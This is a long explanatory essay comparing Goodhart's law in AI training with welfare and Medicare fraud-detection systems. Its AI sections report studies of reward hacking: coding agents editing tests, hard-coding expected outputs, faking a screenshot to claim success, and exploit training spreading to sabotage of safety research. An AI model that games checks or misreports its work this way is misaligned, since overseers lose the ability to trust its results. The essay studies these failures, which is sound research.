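Mathematical work on Goodhart's law agrees that the type of error matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. When errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows the size of the error to depend on the goal's value. In one case, where the goal cannot go below zero, its expected value falls toward zero as the score rises. So the claim that strong optimization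 ruins *any* imperfect measure is mathematically false. It may still be true of the measures people use in practice, if those tend to have rare, large faults.

### Early experiments

The best-known early case is a boat-racing game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in 2016, in which the trained agent drove in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Pan and colleagues (2022) tried deliberately imperfect proxy rewards in nine settings. According to Skalse and colleagues, training exploited the proxy in five of them. In some runs the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed. Pan and colleagues also found that more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

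Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall more precisely in language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its predictions to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

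With both methods, the score from the large model rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For the method that keeps the best of *n* answers, the true score followed the curve

*R = d(α − βd)*

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at *d = α/(2β)* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

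Normally distributed errors can't explain such a curve, because with them the true score would never fall. Optimization did less damage to the true score when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons. The size of the language model had surprisingly little effect. For models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between proxy and true score was also similar. This conflicts with the finding that more capable agents exploit proxies more, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

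### Coding agents that pass the tests

Language models now also work as agents that write and edit software. Tests usually check their work by running the code and comparing its output with the expected answers. In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, tried an agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

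This result shows a gap between the measure and the goal but not exploitation, because code can fail a review for innocent reasons, such as poor documentation. METR has more direct evidence. It used the reasoning that models write out as they work to catalogue cases of cheating in its evaluations, and concluded that the models were aware that users would not want this behavior and did it anyway.

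*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) modifies existing programming tasks so that an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Some tasks have a single wrong test, and others have two tests that contradict each other. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a contradiction. An agent that passes must have broken these rules, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

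When each task had a single wrong test, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks that involved fixing bugs in real software with many files, and 2.9 percent of the short programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a test's input and returned the answer the test required, or created an object that counts as equal to anything. Some counted how often the test called a function, so that the function could return two different answers for the same input.

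These rates describe what agents do when honest work is certain to fail, so they are probably much higher than the rates in ordinary use. In early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using tasks that can be solved honestly. On the hardest tasks, 16 percent of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the work was done. METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* says that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to finish them. METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

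80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes this exploitation to training, which rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. That explanation is plausible, but researchers can confirm it only by watching exploitation develop during training, not by testing finished models.

### Learning the gap between the proxy and the goal

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters on about 3,200 programming problems. They rewarded it according to the share of tests its code passed in an incomplete set. The program that ran the tests had three known flaws: code could redefine what counts as equal, exit before the tests ran, or change a configuration file. They used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to measure whether the code worked.

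The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86 percent, while the rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent around training step 100 and then fell to 12 percent. By the end, about 65 percent of solutions passed the incomplete tests while failing nearly all of the complete ones.

Throughout training, Beigi and colleagues also showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. Two other AI models graded the replies. The model learned to judge correctness around step 27, to predict test results around step 47, and to explain exploits around step 103. It did not exploit the tests frequently until about step 164.

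The model's written reasoning also changed. At step 40, it described 82 percent of the test-exploiting solutions it discussed as correct. By step 200, it described 14 percent as correct and 74 percent as wrong. This shift suggests that the model's exploitation of the tests was not simply a failure to recognize bad code.

At step 180 the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. When they closed two of the three holes, exploitation moved to the third, which accounted for 85 to 91 percent of all exploits. The strong view predicts this result when designers only partly repair a measure.

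When the researchers rewarded the model on the complete tests instead, exploitation fell from 40 percent to 6 percent within 20 steps, and later to 3 percent. The model could still explain the exploits when asked. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward, and frequent exploitation returned within 22 steps; it had taken 164 steps the first time.

Beigi and colleagues counted a solution as an exploit only if it failed the complete tests, so their exploitation rate would not have included any exploits of the complete tests themselves. Their result therefore doesn't show that a better measure solves the problem. They also built the holes themselves, so the study doesn't measure how often a typical set of tests has holes like these.

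Models can learn to exploit a measure from the examples they imitate, as well as through search during training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) studied models that could either solve a math puzzle or tamper with the program that checked the answer. When as few as 1 percent of the example solutions they first imitated contained tampering, the models learned to tamper, and later reinforcement learning made it more common. A measure can therefore work well with one model and fail with another that saw slightly different examples, even if both get the same amount of optimization.

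Learning to exploit a measure can also change how a model behaves outside the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained on exploitable coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat.

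In the runs where the model learned to exploit the tests, it did so nearly every time by the end of training. Its misconduct scores also rose on evaluations unrelated to coding, such as whether it would frame a colleague for a crime. These scores did not rise in runs where the model never learned the exploits. When the training prompt described the exploits as acceptable, the model still learned them, but its misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that had not. The rise in misconduct therefore seems to depend on what the exploit means in context as well as on the reward it earns. Because the model was given hints about the exploits, the experiment is a poor guide to how often models would discover them unaided.

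### The pull toward tasks a program can check

AI developers' choice of training tasks may be the closest parallel to an agency's choice of easy cases. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each of a very large number of attempts. A program can check a math answer or run tests in moments, whereas an expert might need hours to judge a business plan. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train on work that a program can check, much as the IRS has a reason to audit what it can verify by letter.

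Such checks are objective but narrow. Wang and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer does not test how the model reached it. A model can earn the full reward by guessing the answer and making up the reasoning.

METR's findings fit this account. In early 2026 it found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding an existing program or finding security flaws. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or modeling an adversary. Training on checkable tasks would produce this pattern, but the cause could also be that such tasks are better represented in the text that models learn from, or are easier for them.

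Even among checkable tasks, training learns more from some than from others. A common method, which both Beigi and colleagues and Jose and Stastny used, has the model try each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance that a group of 8 attempts contains both a success and a failure is

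*1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸*

| Chance of solving the problem in one try | Chance of a useful group of 8 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |

The model is about 125 times as likely to learn something from a problem it solves half the time as from one it solves once in a thousand tries. This is true even if nobody chooses the easier problems. The model is like the office that never opens a type B case and so never learns what those cases are worth, except that it does attempt the hard problems and still learns almost nothing from them.

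Partial credit reduces the effect because failed attempts can then earn different scores. For this reason, Beigi and colleagues rewarded code for the share of tests it passed. But partial credit is also a proxy, since code that passes most of the tests may be no closer to working than code that passes fewer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, looked for the effect in trained models. With one try per problem, models trained on checkable rewards solved more problems than they had before training, but with many tries, the original models solved more. Training seemed to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, and less likely to solve some they had solved only rarely.

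Later work disputes how general this is. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, after which it solved some problems that the original never solved, however many tries the original had. Wen and colleagues (2025) objected to counting correct final answers, because a model with enough tries will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When they counted only solutions with correct reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead of the originals. If they are right, part of the original models' advantage came from a flawed measure.

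Reinforcement learning can go beyond what it started with in some settings. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered corner patterns that people had developed over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for new ones that professionals now study. Playing against itself helped keep the problems at the right level, because an opponent of equal strength wins about half the games, and the training signal is strongest at that win rate.

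### Measures that hold up

AlphaGo Zero is also a counterexample to the strong view, because intense optimization made it better at what its designers wanted. Its reward for winning a game of Go is hardly a proxy, though, since winning is the goal. Most of the 26 stories Dharna and colleagues collected involve less exact measures, and they include both discoveries and exploits. The researchers chose stories that were surprising, so the collection can't show how often optimization goes wrong.

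Many rougher measures work well enough too. Pan and colleagues found no exploitation in four of the nine settings they tried. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, early optimization brought real improvement even against a flawed reward model. Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem implies that nearly every proxy is hackable, wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward exploitation in practice by taking some care.

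Exploitation also varies far more than a general law would suggest. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 short puzzles with contradictory tests. It cheated on 92 percent of them with a loose prompt, but on only 1 percent of the same puzzles when the prompt told it to stop and report any flawed test. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the strict prompt lowered the rate from more than 85 percent to 33 percent.

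The same strict prompt reduced cheating much less on the tasks with many files, where GPT-5 still cheated 54 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent under a looser prompt. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7, so greater capability doesn't have to bring more cheating.

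A defender of the strong view could reply that a low rate may only mean that the search hasn't gone far enough. The table of rare faults shows how a measure can look sound at 100 options and fail at 10,000. Zhong and colleagues found some evidence of this kind when they let agents submit several times and see which tests had failed. The average success rate on ordinary bug-fixing tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent, and the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33 to 38 percent. Most of the cheating, however, already occurred with a single attempt.

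## Do fraud detection systems find fraud or errors that are easy to record?

To prove fraud, an investigator has to show that a person knew a claim was false, which can take interviews, bank records and a court case. An overpayment is much easier to establish, since an official may only need to compare the claim with a payslip. A benefits office is therefore likely to have many recorded overpayments and few proven frauds. If it counts both as hits and trains a model on them, the model may mainly learn to predict who makes mistakes.

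Public accounts also often combine fraud and errors. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, made an estimated $56.7 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, according to MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on the program. That total includes honest billing errors and payments with too little paperwork to tell whether they were proper.

Honest mistakes are also easier to catch, because nobody is hiding them. Suppose that in one group of claimants, 30 percent were overpaid because of a mistake and 1 percent because of fraud, while in a second group, 5 percent were overpaid because of a mistake and 10 percent because of fraud. Suppose also that checks catch 90 percent of the mistakes and 40 percent of the frauds.

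| Per 100 checks | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes found | 27 | 4.5 |
| Frauds found | 0.4 | 4 |
| Hit rate | 27.4% | 8.5% |
| Money found, at €1,000 per mistake and €8,000 per fraud | €30,200 | €36,500 |

A model that predicts hits will send investigators to group 1, although group 2 has ten times as much fraud. A model that predicts amounts will send them to group 2, but only because the frauds here are so large. If the average fraud were below €6,250, group 1 would also yield more money.

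### Rotterdam's fraud label

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year on average. Some only had to hand over documents such as bank statements, but investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

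Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent two years obtaining the model, the code that built it and the training data. The city accidentally released the training data inside a web page of charts. The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations, according to a story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The data for each investigation included 315 facts about the person and a label of fraud or no fraud.

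The fraud label covered accidental violations as well as deliberate ones. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city calls the predicted outcome "unlawfulness", meaning that the benefit it paid did not match the person's situation. A model trained on this label can't distinguish fraud from mistakes, however accurate it is. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025), which traces the model's inputs to older Dutch ideas about race and gender, describes its training data as "known fraud cases", although the label also covered mistakes.

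The model wasn't very accurate. When the city investigated people at random, about 21 percent had broken a rule. The city's internal evaluation found the model only 50 percent better than random selection. If that means 50 percent more hits, about 32 percent of the people the model selected had broken a rule.

Rotterdam also had selective labels. Some of its past investigations were random, but others started from anonymous tips or from themes, such as all young men on welfare in a particular neighborhood. About half the people in the training data had a violation on record. Only 52 people in the data, or 0.4 percent, were under 27, although that age group made up about 7 percent of recipients. Yet age influenced the score more than any other input, and being young raised the score.

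To test the model, the reporters made two copies of the training data, gave everyone in one copy a certain characteristic and everyone in the other the opposite, and compared how many people scored above the high-risk threshold. People were 2.2 times as likely to score above it with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. When the reporters combined several characteristics, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score above it as a single Dutch man.

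These tests measure what raises a score but not whether the score is wrong, because the reporters never received the outcomes of the investigations. People who struggle with Dutch may well make more mistakes on Dutch forms, in which case the model was finding errors, as it was trained to do. Or earlier investigators may have scrutinized migrants more closely. The outcomes of the random investigations could have distinguished between these explanations, but the city did not release them.

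Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors criticized it. The city later tried to design a replacement but gave up after finding that it could not rule out inputs that stand in for a person's origin.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam worked on a model called Smart Check to screen new welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes the doubtful ones to an investigator. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first step so that the city could investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated.

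According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check used 15 inputs about the applicant's address, housing, earlier benefits, assets and income. None of them recorded gender or ethnic background, though some could be related to both. The model gave each application a score, and staff investigated those that scored above 0.56.

The system predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy." Its training labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its labeling was open to interpretation. The label was a less direct measure of fraud than Rotterdam's because it recorded a judgment that an application deserved a closer look. An honest applicant with confusing paperwork could easily be judged that way.

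The first version treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality differently, but the direction of the bias depended on the measure.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

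The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When two groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, a model generally can't make all of these measures equal. The city chose to equalize the second, reasoning that needless investigations should burden each group equally.

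Reweighting changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labeled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among the other cases, which weakened the link between nationality and the label. In the model's first version, non-Western applicants had been almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. Reweighting nearly removed the difference.

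The city then ran a pilot on real applications, from April to July 2023 according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men.

The system also failed to meet the city's main aim. Investigations went up, but the applications investigated were about as likely to deserve it as those caseworkers had chosen. Much of the increase probably came from a cutoff that was too low for ordinary applications. It suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city could have raised the cutoff, but that would not have explained the new bias.

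The comparison with caseworkers is rough, because Smart Check replaced them completely during the pilot and nobody judged the same applications both ways. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes the decision to continuing bias, no gain over the caseworkers and growing political pressure. The city had spent hundreds of thousands of euros on the model. Even if it had worked, it would have predicted which applications city staff would find suspicious.

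### What the French score predicts

France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), pays 13.8 million households a month and scores all of them. According to its unusually full account of the system, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the score predicts overpayments that total at least €600 and have lasted at least six months, whether or not they were intentional. CNAF states that all its checks look for errors in what people declare, except those that come from a separate national unit for serious fraud.

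The agency built the model from 12,000 random checks, so its training labels are not selective like Rotterdam's. To avoid feedback loops, the agency also keeps the model fixed for several years instead of retraining it on cases it selected. In the random checks, 18 percent of households had an overpayment large and long enough to count. That rate would mean about 2.5 million households nationwide, far more than the 166,000 checks the score led to in 2024.

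CNAF gives a reason for each input to the model. The table shows a few of them, from the version that covers the period before a recent reform of the forms. An odds ratio of 2 means that a characteristic doubles the odds of a large overpayment, other things being equal.

| Household | Share with a large overpayment | Odds ratio | CNAF's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian manages the file | 6% | 0.3 | The guardian helps with the forms |
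| Partner recorded as not working | 29% | 1.3 | People forget to report a partner's new job |
| Child over 19 at home | 32% | 1.5 | People forget to report the child's earnings |
| More than €250 a month of in-work benefit | 42% | 2.7 | The rules are complex and the sums are large |

Almost all the reasons explain honest errors. The guardian row is the strongest evidence of this, because help with the forms should do more to prevent mistakes than lies. But "forgetting" is CNAF's interpretation, and someone who hides a partner's job would look the same in the data.

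Checks chosen by a score aimed at errors can still find fraud. In 2024, officials classed 7 percent of the score-led checks as fraud, or about 11,600 cases. These made up 26 percent of all the frauds the agency detected, which implies a total of about 45,000. The other 2.4 million checks, by staff, therefore found fraud at most about 1.4 percent of the time, so score-led checks found it at least about five times as often. The score accounted for nearly half of all home visits, where inspectors have wider powers, but less than 5 percent of checks on documents, so part of the difference must come from the method of checking.

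Fraud also makes up a larger share of the money than of the cases. In a press kit, CNAF reported €449.2 million of detected fraud for 2024, an average of around €10,000 per case. All its checks that year found roughly €1.26 billion in overpayments, so if the two figures cover the same checks, over a third of the money came from fraud. The score's target gives a €10,000 fraud no more weight than a €600 mistake. If CNAF predicted amounts instead, it would probably find more fraud without having to prove intent in its training data.

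### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organizations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn CNAF's refusal to withdraw the score. They argue that the score discriminates and breaches data protection law. Ten more organizations joined in January 2026. The coalition wants the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose ruling would apply across the EU, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The coalition has also given the court a 2025 internal CNAF study that it says acknowledged discriminatory effects.

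CNAF replaced the disputed model that same month and published the new one's code. CNAF dropped gender, nationality, address and records of how people contact the agency as inputs. It kept income and benefit amounts, which it considers unavoidable when benefits depend on income. The claimants extended their objections to the new model in a February filing (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). In January, they had expected a hearing that spring.

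One question for the court is whether the score amounts to an automated decision, which EU law restricts. CNAF points out that inspectors choose from a ranked list, use other information and plan their home visits partly around travel. But in minutes from November 2025, published by CNAF, a working group of its own ethics committee warned that a court could treat the score as an automated decision if it largely determines who gets checked, even though a person makes the final choice.

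The difference between fraud and error also matters to the claimants' argument that the score is disproportionate to its aim of reducing overpayments. CNAF could defend the score more easily if the aim were to catch fraud, which is a stronger reason to score tens of millions of people every month. But CNAF states in its own documents that the aim is to find errors.

### Contractors paid for what they recover

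Investigators who are paid a share of the money they find have a direct reason to prefer findings that are quick to make and hard to dispute. Medicare has paid its recovery auditors this way since 2005. These auditors are private firms that review claims the program has already paid. They identified about $1.03 billion in improper payments during the three-year trial, according to a 2008 evaluation by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. About 96 percent of that amount was overpayments, and about 85 percent of the overpayments came from hospital inpatient care.

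Inpatient claims are large, and an auditor can often judge one from a single medical file. About 40 percent of the overpayments were for care that the auditors considered medically unnecessary or given in the wrong setting, such as an overnight stay for a patient the hospital could have treated as an outpatient. Another 35 percent involved incorrect billing codes, and only about 8 percent involved missing or insufficient documents. The firms chose high-value claims where they could argue that the hospital should have billed less, without having to show that it had lied.

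The inspector general of the US health department found in *Recovery Audit Contractors' Fraud Referrals* (2010) that the recovery audit firms referred only two cases of potential fraud during the whole trial. Medicare has other contractors to investigate fraud, which accounts for some of the low number. But the firms also earned no fee on a case that turned out to be fraud, so a firm that suspected a hospital of cheating earned more by treating the claim as a billing error.

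Medicare began a related experiment in January 2026, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Contractors review certain treatments before Medicare pays for them, in most cases before the patient receives them. CMS pays the contractors a percentage of the value of the requests they deny, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*. The advocacy group CCAGW (2026) puts the share at 10 to 20 percent. At that rate, a contractor would earn $1,000 to $2,000 before adjustments for denying a $10,000 treatment, whether the doctor invented the patient's condition or described a real one badly.

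CMS disputes that this rewards denial. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS says contractors have an incentive to get the decision right the first time, because CMS monitors denials and can cut their payments or remove them from the program. CMS also adjusts each payment for the contractor's quality. A clinician must review every denial, and doctors can resubmit a request or appeal.

The best of these safeguards may be the timing of the payment, which CMS calculates after doctors have finished resubmitting. A contractor therefore earns nothing from a denial over a missing document if the doctor later supplies it. But if the doctor gives up, the denial stands and the contractor gets paid, much as the IRS records a change in tax when a taxpayer never answers its letter. The share of denials that doctors never contest would therefore be a more useful early result than total savings.

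The savings may be hard to interpret. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicts only a modest effect in the first year. Most of the spending under review is on skin substitutes for treating wounds, and that spending has grown mainly because of higher prices. CMS introduced new, lower payment rates for these products the day WISeR started, so a fall in spending in 2026 could easily come from those rates and have little to do with the contractors.

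### Card fraud and the customer who complains

Banks that screen card payments have evidence that welfare offices lack, because their customers usually notice stolen money and report it. Customers can report any payment, including one the bank's system rated as safe.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes two sets of labels that mark payments as fraudulent or genuine. For the first set, the system flags the most suspicious payments each day, and investigators check as many as they can, often by calling the cardholder. These labels arrive within a day or so, but they cover only payments that the system already suspected. The second set comes later, when customers dispute payments they don't recognize on their statements. After a set period, the bank assumes that all the remaining payments were genuine.

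Suppose a bank handles 200,000 payments a day, its investigators can check 100, and customers have a week to complain. A week of payments produces 700 labels from investigators and, once the time to complain has passed, 1.4 million labels based on whether customers complained. If the bank trains one model on all of them, the investigators' labels hardly affect the result, even though they are the most recent and fraudsters change their methods quickly. If it trains only on the investigators' labels, it has the same problem as Rotterdam.

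Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a separate model on each stream and then combined their predictions:

*combined score = α·P_F + (1 − α)·P_D*

Here *P_F* is the probability of fraud from the model trained on investigators' findings, *P_D* is the probability from the model trained on delayed reports, and *α* is the weight given to *P_F*. In tests on more than 75 million real payments, combining the two models this way gave more accurate alerts than training one model on all the data.

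The second stream also lets a bank estimate how much fraud it misses. If investigators confirm 60 frauds in a week and customers report another 140 that the system never flagged, the system caught 30 percent of the known fraud.

A customer's report comes close to the definition of fraud because it establishes that someone used the card without permission. The evidence is imperfect, though, because people overlook small charges and some dispute purchases they made themselves. In many scams the victim approves the payment, so the bank has to decide whether to count it as fraud. Payments that nobody reports are labeled "genuine" by default, so unnoticed fraud trains the model to treat similar payments as safe.

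Welfare fraud has no individual victim who could spot it on a statement. The nearest equivalent is a record from an outsider, such as an employer's wage report, and the French agency already uses such records for most of its corrections. Automatic comparisons with other organizations' data made up 92 percent of its 31.5 million checks in 2024. These comparisons work well for wages and unemployment benefits, but nobody sends the agency a record when a recipient starts living with a partner without declaring it.

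### The defense that errors cost money too

Agencies reply that they have good reason to look for errors. An honest overpayment of €5,000 costs the public as much as a fraudulent one. Rotterdam also argued that finding mistakes early helps recipients, because the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more they owe when the city asks for the money back. CNAF makes a similar argument, and notes that a quarter of the money its checks correct goes to people who had received too little.

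This is a convincing defense of checking for errors, but it means the system should be judged by a different standard. Home visits that might be reasonable for suspected fraud are hard to justify for someone who misread a form. Some people flagged by Rotterdam's model had their benefits cut or had to make large repayments over small mistakes.

An agency that wants to reduce errors should also look for underpayments, which CNAF's score does not predict. CNAF says it focuses on overpayments because 60 percent of them remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 percent of underpayments. That is a fair reason to put overpayments first when staff are scarce.

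Better forms may reduce errors more than better selection of cases to investigate. Since March 2025 France has filled in people's income declarations for two major benefits with figures from employers and other agencies. CNAF expects this to greatly reduce both kinds of error in those benefits. The change requires no investigation, and it helps most the people who are most likely to make mistakes.

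The reform could also help show whether the score has been finding fraud or mistakes. Pre-filled figures should prevent most honest mistakes about wages, but they do little about a hidden partner or cash earnings. If the score's hit rate drops sharply where the new forms apply, many of the earlier hits were probably mistakes, though some may have been lies about wages, which the forms also prevent. For the new forms, CNAF has added an input that looks more like a sign of intent. The odds of a large overpayment nearly triple when a claimant has lowered the pre-filled income at least twice, by an average of more than €150 a month, and no specialist has checked the change. But the claimant may have been correcting an employer's error.

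Random checks would give a more direct answer. CNAF does 6,000 a year and could report the share that find fraud, alongside the 7 percent for score-led checks. If 2 percent of random checks find fraud, score-led checks find it three and a half times as often as chance. If the share is close to 7 percent, the score helps to find only errors. A sample of 6,000 is large enough to tell these cases apart, since a rate of 2 percent would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

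For a fair comparison, inspectors would have to examine both groups equally thoroughly. The officials who decide whether a case was fraud should not know how the agency selected it, because a high score could make an ambiguous case look deliberate. CNAF plans to compare its model with a random draw and with picking the households that receive the most money. As measures, it lists the share of cases with an overpayment, the share that meet the model's target, and the amounts found, but not the share that were fraud.

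## Is choosing easy cases the same failure as exploiting a reward?

A fraud model that mostly finds honest mistakes and a coding agent that passes its tests with broken code both score well on a measure that differs from the goal. If the two failures are the same, a remedy that works in a welfare office might also work in an AI laboratory, but copying remedies could waste money or do harm if the failures only look alike.

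### The case that they are the same

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks shift effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this result to AI. In their model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let *w_i* be the real worth of quality *i* and *r_i* its weight in the evaluation. The agent behaves as if a quality that the evaluation covers were worth

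*λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i*

and as if any other quality were worth only *(1 − λ)·w_i*. Here *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the score drives the agent instead of the real goal. Whenever *λ* is above zero and the evaluation leaves something out, the agent's effort differs from the best split, and what the evaluation leaves out tends to get too little.

The model applies equally well to a tax examiner. Suppose an examiner has 100 hours to divide between finding unpaid tax, which goes on the record, and explaining the rules to people, which does not. The two tasks are equally valuable, and the value of each grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. The best split is 50 hours each. If *λ* is 0.5 and the score reflects the true value of finding unpaid tax, the examiner spends 80 hours on the recorded work, and the total value is 5 percent below the maximum. If *λ* is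 0.9, the examiner spends 99 hours on it, and the loss is 23 percent.

So the proof that some distortion is inevitable doesn't show that it is large. Wang and Huang also argue that the distortion grows without limit as AI agents get more tools, because any two tools can interact in ways that need testing. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Evaluation may well cover a shrinking share of what matters, but that alone need not increase the loss. If the examiner had one recorded duty and 99 unrecorded ones, with *λ* at 0.5, the loss would be only about 0.5 percent. It would grow only if the score put much more weight on the recorded duty.

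The record also differs from the goal for similar reasons in each field. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that people have to choose a measure with limited time and resources. A journal has to decide whether to accept a study before knowing if it will replicate. Similarly, the IRS can't wait 14 years to see how an audit affects later compliance, and an AI developer can't wait years to find out whether a program is still easy to maintain.

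### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms by which a measure stops tracking a goal.

A *regressional* failure happens with any inexact measure, because choosing the highest scores also means choosing cases where the score is too high. When a tax model ranks returns by predicted adjustment, some rank near the top only because the model overestimates their adjustments.

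In an *extremal* failure, the measure works in the ordinary range but fails outside it, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In one example, Gao and colleagues measured the true scores of a language model's answers, which rose and then fell as optimization moved the answers away from the model's usual ones.

A *causal* failure occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Good answers may tend to be long because they are informative, so a reward model may learn to favor length. Training then makes the answers longer but no better.

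An *adversarial* failure requires another party with different aims. For example, thieves who learn that a bank checks large card payments can steal through small ones instead. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the person using the measure creates the problem by paying for results. They call these cobra effects, after a story, perhaps untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Medicare's recovery auditors had this kind of incentive, because they earned a share of what they recovered and nothing for finding fraud.

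Regressional and extremal failures can arise from simply choosing items on a list, but a causal failure requires an action that changes the situation. An audit model that just ranks returns can therefore produce only the first two kinds, while a trained agent can produce all four. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a measure deliberately. METR caught an agent faking a screenshot in 2026, which suggests that newer models are powerful enough.

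### Ranking cases and changing them

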